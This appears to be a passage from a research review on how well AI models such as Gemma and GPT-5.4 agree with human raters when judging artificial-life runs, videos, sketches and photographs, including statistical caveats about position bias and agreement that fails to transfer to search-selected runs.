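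These ranges understate the uncertainty because only three students judged each term. For "weirdly", their agreement with Gemma ran from 43% to 77%, a wider spread than chance would usually produce over 30 choices. Three other students could have given a very different average.

The students may also have disagreed with one another just as much. Each student had a different starting population, so the study couldn't measure how often they agreed. Miyazaki and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate differences between participants from each participant's own inconsistency. A second student could have provided a benchmark in a few minutes by judging the same 30 opening pairs. The low figures come from the first generation, so fatigue doesn't explain them, though the students did report being tired by the end of their 600 choices.

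The students and Gemma saw the same pictures but were given different instructions. The students' instructions were in Japanese and defined "adorably" as charming enough to inspire affection and joy, while Gemma's were in English and did not define the word.

The students' instructions described the animats as living creatures, while Gemma's prompt called them "tracked red objects". When choosing for "adorably", students mentioned animal faces and the movements of small animals. Gemma most often cited "fluidity", in 46% of its choices. Its prompt gave it little reason to look for faces, because it described the animats as objects. Repeating the test with "creature" in the prompt would show how much of the disagreement comes from the instructions.

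#### Why the bodies still looked alike

Despite the weak agreement on individual pairs, Miyazaki and colleagues found similar tendencies in the evolved bodies. Under "weirdly", both the students' and Gemma's animats spread or opened widely as they moved. Under "solemnly", both tended to be nearly square, although the students preferred solid bodies and Gemma's often had hollows. The bodies were least alike under "adorably", where the students' animats looked more clearly like animals.

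Weak agreement on pairs can be compatible with a similar outcome, because selection accumulates small preferences. Suppose 10% of a population has some trait, such as a body that opens widely. Whenever a chooser compares an animat that has the trait with one that lacks it, the trait wins 60% of the time. If x is the share of the population with the trait, the share in the next generation is on average

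x + 0.2x(1 − x).

After 20 generations, ignoring mutation and luck, about 85% of the population has the trait. Two independent choosers who each pick the animat with the trait 60% of the time would both produce such a population. But they would agree on only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the pairs in which exactly one animat has the trait, and on 50% of the other pairs. Thirty choices, or even 90, are too few to detect such a small shared preference.

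Some of the similarity may have causes other than shared taste. The students' populations started from the same animats as Gemma's, and the simulator allows only certain kinds of body. Random selection from those starting populations would show how much similarity to expect without a judge.

The researchers also knew which term each animat had evolved under when they compared the bodies. For a more systematic comparison, they drew a map that placed similar animats close together, but they based it on Gemma's descriptions of the pictures, so two different bodies that Gemma describes in the same words end up close together. People who don't know the terms could instead sort the final animats into groups.

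The most direct test would be to show people unlabelled animats from Gemma's first and last generations and ask which are more adorable. Without this test, the study shows that a small model can steer evolution in a consistent direction, but not that this direction matches what people mean by "adorable".

### Videos, drawings and photographs

Agreement between models and people looks much better in some related visual tasks, although the best figures often come from easier comparisons. *WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested interactive world models, which generate video in response to a user's controls. GPT-5.4 scored how well each video matched a written description of its scene. Three people, who didn't know which system had made each video, scored 126 of them with the same checklist. The table gives the average scores, including those for reference videos from the Unity game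 engine.

| System | Model's score | People's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unity reference | 0.917 | 0.904 | +0.013 |
| LingBot-World | 0.890 | 0.843 | +0.047 |
| Project Genie | 0.890 | 0.780 | +0.110 |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0.778 | 0.522 | +0.256 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 0.732 | 0.505 | +0.227 |

Spearman's correlation between the two rankings is 0.90. GPT-5.4 and the raters ordered nine of the ten pairs of systems the same way, for a Kendall correlation of 0.80. Of the 120 possible rankings of five systems, five match the human ranking at least this well, so a random ranking would do so about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-5.4 can tell good systems from bad ones. But the rankings are based on averages over many videos, and in a search the model has to judge one run at a time.

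Hu and colleagues note that the model's scores are systematically too high, and they use them only for comparisons. The inflation is also very uneven. GPT-5.4's scores were almost exactly right for the reference videos and far too high for the two weakest systems. If a researcher accepted every system that scored above 0.7, all five would pass on the model's scores, but only three would pass on people's scores. A judge of artificial life with this fault would rank simulated worlds fairly well but still accept many bad ones.

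*WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between a model and human experts on individual runs. AI agents wrote programs to simulate physical events such as falling cloth and rising smoke, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored the resulting videos on four criteria, using 20 frames from each. Experts scored 231 of the videos using the same frames and criteria. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with the experts', compared with 0.62 between experts on 40 videos that more than one of them had scored.

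The model's correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.62 between two experts, doesn't show that the model is a better judge than an expert. With 40 videos, the 95% range for the human figure is about 0.39 to 0.78, which includes 0.73. The comparison is also slightly unfair to people, because two experts' scores contain two sets of personal quirks and slips, while the model's score is an average of five attempts, which removes some of its random variation. If such individual noise is the only reason two experts correlate at 0.62 rather than 1, a judge with no noise would correlate with one of them at √0.62, or about 0.79.

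*Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026) reports a similar result, with models agreeing more closely with the average of two experts than the experts did with each other. It calls this a statistical artefact, because an average is smoother than either expert's ratings. For a fair comparison, researchers can leave out one person at a time and compare how well that person and the model match the average of the rest.

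A model and people can agree closely and both be wrong. In Jiang and colleagues' study, a simulation of colliding billiard balls got a visual score of 99.5 out of 100, although a program that read the simulation's saved state found a serious error in its momentum. Experts shown only the 20 frames the judge saw would probably have missed the error too. Showing people the same evidence as the judge is the right way to compare them, but it means they can miss the same errors.

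#### Creativity ratings

Artificial-life pictures are often sparser than rendered videos, and judges may find sparse pictures harder to rate. Orwig and Beaty (2026), in *How LLMs See Creativity*, had six models rate the creativity of 992 AI-generated images and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches. Three trained raters had scored each image, and about 50 had scored each sketch. The models' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.57 to 0.68 on the images and 0.29 to 0.68 on the sketches. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.68 on both, while GPT-5.4 Mini dropped from 0.61 on the images to 0.29 on the sketches.

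Part of the agreement between models and people on sketches came from how much was drawn. The share of each picture covered by edges correlated at 0.64 with human ratings, so a program that only measured edges would have done better than most of the models. After Orwig and Beaty controlled for edges, Gemini's correlation fell to 0.56 and GPT-5.4 Mini's to 0.17. Researchers could make the same correction for Lenia runs, using file size or the number of bright regions, to check that a judge isn't just giving busy pictures higher scores.

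The models also rated the images higher than people did and the sketches lower. On a scale from 1 to 5, the images averaged 2.39 from people and 2.67 to 3.63 from the models. The sketches averaged 2.95 from people and 1.79 to 2.19 from the models. For the sketches, the models were prompted to rate the originality of the idea and not its artistic quality.

A judge can therefore rank pictures quite well within each set and still be wrong about which set is better. If this applies to simulations, a model may underrate the Game of Life's plain squares compared with Lenia's glossy blobs. A correlation within one substrate wouldn't reveal this, so researchers comparing substrates need people to rate runs from all of them on a single scale.

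Orwig and Beaty also found that asking models to reason before rating didn't improve their agreement with people, and lowered it for one model. Agreement depended little on whether a model recognised the object. The correlation was 0.49 when the model had correctly identified what a sketch showed and 0.43 when it hadn't. It was highest, at 0.55, for 82 sketches that people couldn't agree how to label. This is mildly encouraging for judging Lenia, where most shapes don't depict anything.

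#### A question that almost everything passes

In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on 1,000 photographs from Flickr. For each photograph, they asked five people whether it was interesting. At least four of the five gave the same answer for 92% of the photographs, and that answer was "yes" 99.9% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with people on 93.6% of these photographs.

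The stronger model's kappa is about 0 because almost none of the photographs were uninteresting. The weaker Llama 3.2 had a higher raw agreement, 98.3%, because it answered "yes" more often. Abdullahu and Grabner call the single-photograph results meaningless, and suggest that asking people or models whether something is interesting makes them look for something interesting. Asking a judge "Is anything alive here?" could easily make it look for life in the same way.

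They then asked people and GPT-4o to choose the more interesting photograph in each of 2,500 pairs. On 36% of the pairs, GPT-4o chose whichever photograph came second, even when the order was swapped. The researchers discarded those pairs, and GPT-4o matched the human majority on 66.2% of the rest. A search would have to decide the discarded pairs too, and if it picked at random, overall agreement would be about 60%.

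### Whether agreement transfers

A check on one set of items may not apply to another. *A Matter of Interest* tested this with maths problems. In its main experiment, 63 people and 12 models rated how interesting 18 problems were, all taken or adapted from school competitions. The squared correlation between a model's average ratings and people's ranged from 0.48 to 0.78. Between two random halves of the people it was 0.72, so the best models predicted people's ratings about as well as another group of people did.

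The sample was small and included at least one very easy item, the control problem "What is 28 + 13?" Any judge that recognises such a problem as dull gets a higher correlation. A check in artificial life would have the same weakness if its dull runs were all blank screens.

The researchers then had other people rate problems that three of the models had written. Agreement was much lower on these problems, where the best model's correlation with people was 0.336, compared with about 0.88 for the best model on the human-written problems. The models that matched people best on the human-written problems also tended not to match them best on the model-written ones. Across the models, alignment with people on one set had a correlation of −0.45 with alignment on the other. With only about a dozen models, the true value could be from about −0.8 to 0.2, but a strong positive relationship is unlikely.

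Part of the drop may be noise, because the second set of human ratings had only 360 judgements from 30 people. The model-written problems may also have been more alike in quality, which would make them harder to rank. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of problem are different, and they fell in separate regions on a map of their embeddings.

All of these explanations would apply to a search in artificial life, where researchers check a judge on random runs and then use it on runs it has selected. In the worked example, where the judge's errors vary as much as the quality of the runs, scores correlate with quality at 0.71 over all runs but at only about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. The judge is no worse than before, but the selected runs all have similar scores, so a researcher can learn little from the remaining differences about which run is best.

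A search can lower agreement further, because it may find runs unlike anything in the random sample and select for the judge's errors on them. None of the visual studies above tested this by having people rate the winners of a model-guided search. In *WorldSolver*, for example, the agents never saw the scoring criteria, so they could not exploit them.

Researchers should repeat the comparison between the judge and people as a search continues, using new raters and runs from the latest generation. Asking people to choose between pairs of high-scoring runs would be especially useful, since the judge has to make those choices late in a search. If people and the judge agree on 80% of random pairs but only 52% of high-scoring pairs, further search will mostly raise the judge's scores without producing runs that people prefer.

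### When people disagree too

When a model and a person disagree about which run is more interesting, the evidence in some cases supports treating human judgement as the standard and the model as wrong. In other cases, it supports the view that people have no single answer for the model to match.

Some errors have nothing to do with taste. GPT-4o's preference for whichever photograph comes second is an error regardless of what people find interesting, because swapping two photographs doesn't change either of them. A model that reports that a Lenia creature divided when it didn't is also wrong, even if some viewers make the same mistake.

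But the photograph study also suggests that people's tastes agree far too little to provide a standard for judges. At least four of five people agreed on 56.3% of the pairs, while five people flipping coins would agree that often on 37.5% of pairs. The difference is consistent with a typical pair splitting people about 70 to 30. In that case, another person would match the majority of the five only about 64% of the time, so GPT-4o's 66.2% on the pairs where it had a stable answer is close to what a person would score. The raters earned one cent per task, however, and some of their disagreement may have been carelessness. Showing them some pairs twice would have helped measure this.

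GPT-4o matched the majority on 73.8% of the pairs where people largely agreed and on 56.5% of the others. Both views predict this pattern, because clear cases are easier to judge correctly and the majority of five people on a divided pair is partly luck.

In one pair of pictures, all five people preferred a bird to a metal sculpture of an insect, while GPT-4o chose the sculpture all five times and praised its craftsmanship. Abdullahu and Grabner suggest that people may not have looked closely enough to notice that the insect was a sculpture. Telling a new group this would show whether the disagreement was about taste or about what was in the picture. The equivalent in artificial life would be to tell viewers the rule behind a dull-looking run, such as one of Langton's ant.

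If people's tastes really differ, matching their average is the wrong target. *A Matter of Interest* also compared the distributions of ratings, by calculating how far a model's ratings would have to move on the 100-point scale to match people's. The distance was 9.5 points between two random halves of the human raters, 12.4 for the closest model, and between 15 and 22 for the others. A model can therefore predict the average well while missing the minority who love a problem that most people find dull.

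Combining models may recover some of this variety. Four models together came within 9.1 points of the human distribution, and the result was almost the same when the researchers chose the models on some problems and tested them on others. Asking one model to play different people may be less effective. Abdullahu and Grabner asked GPT-4o to play people with eight combinations of gender, continent and age. On all 116 pairs where the order didn't affect its answers, it made the same choice for all eight.

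Miyazaki and colleagues explicitly don't treat human choices as the correct answers, because they wanted to study how a model's own preferences shape evolution. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a researcher who claims that a search found worlds people would enjoy watching has to use human choices as the standard, because the claim depends on what people prefer.

When people split evenly on a question, the researcher can narrow it or leave it out. *RealityBench* did not score the acceptability of pictures for one of its tasks because the raters disagreed about what the task required. In an artificial-life search, if viewers split on "Is it alive?" but agree on "Does it hold its shape while it moves?", a researcher could keep only the second question.
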